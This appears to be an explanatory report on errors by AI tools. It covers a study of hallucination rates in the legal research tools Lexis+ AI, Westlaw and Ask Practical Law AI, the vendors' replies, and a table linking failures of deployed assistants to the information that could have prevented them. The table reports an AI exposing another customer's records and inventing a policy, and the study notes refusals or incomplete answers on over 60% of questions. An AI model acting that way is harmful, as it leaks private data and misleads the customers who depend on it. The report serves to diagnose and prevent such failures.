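Although the first two tools had equal hallucination rates, Lexis+ AI gave accurate, supported answers to 65% of the questions, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or refused on more than 60%. Westlaw was accurate on 42% of all questions. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of answers from Lexis+ AI and 44% of those from Westlaw were hallucinations.

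In one error, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. It relied on a real case that, like the old travel policy, had since been replaced.

The first version of the study didn't include Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had denied the researchers access. Thomson Reuters complained that the researchers had tested Ask Practical Law AI on questions it wasn't designed for. The company then gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated more often than Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters said its own tests, based on how customers use the Westlaw tool, showed about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis responded that it had promised only that linked citations would be free of hallucinations, not every statement in an answer.

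The objection about the questions is partly valid because the study deliberately included some difficult ones, so ordinary users may see fewer errors. But the publishers did not release the data behind their own figures, which makes those figures hard to compare with the study's.

No one has publicly retested the same tools with the same questions. The closest equivalent is an October 2025 report from Vals AI, an independent testing company, which compared three other legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers. The AI systems scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%. These results suggest that legal research tools have become competitive with lawyers on such questions, but they don't show whether Lexis and Westlaw have fixed the errors found in 2024.

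### Matching failures to missing information

The next table lists the information that could have prevented each failure. It leaves out calculation and query-writing mistakes, which account for much of Claude Code's trouble even when it had the relevant business rules.

| Failure | Information that could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Counting everyone who can log in as an active customer | The finance department's definition, with its period and exclusions |
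| Returning an internal identifier as the claim number | A description of both columns |
| Including kindergarten in grades 1 to 12 | A correct note on which grades the enrolment column covers |
| Linking database tables incorrectly | A list of valid links, or past queries that staff have checked |
| Quoting an old hotel limit | The date each policy took effect and which one is in force |
| Giving one fund's fee for another | The fund's full name attached to every passage |
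| Comparing two products when four are relevant | A list of the documents the answer has to cover |
| Promising a refund after travel | The airline's rule on completed trips |
| Inventing a one-device policy | The current policies, and whom to ask when none applies |
| Reading out another customer's records | A rule on who may see which information |
| Applying a legal test that a court has abandoned | A record of later decisions that changed the law |
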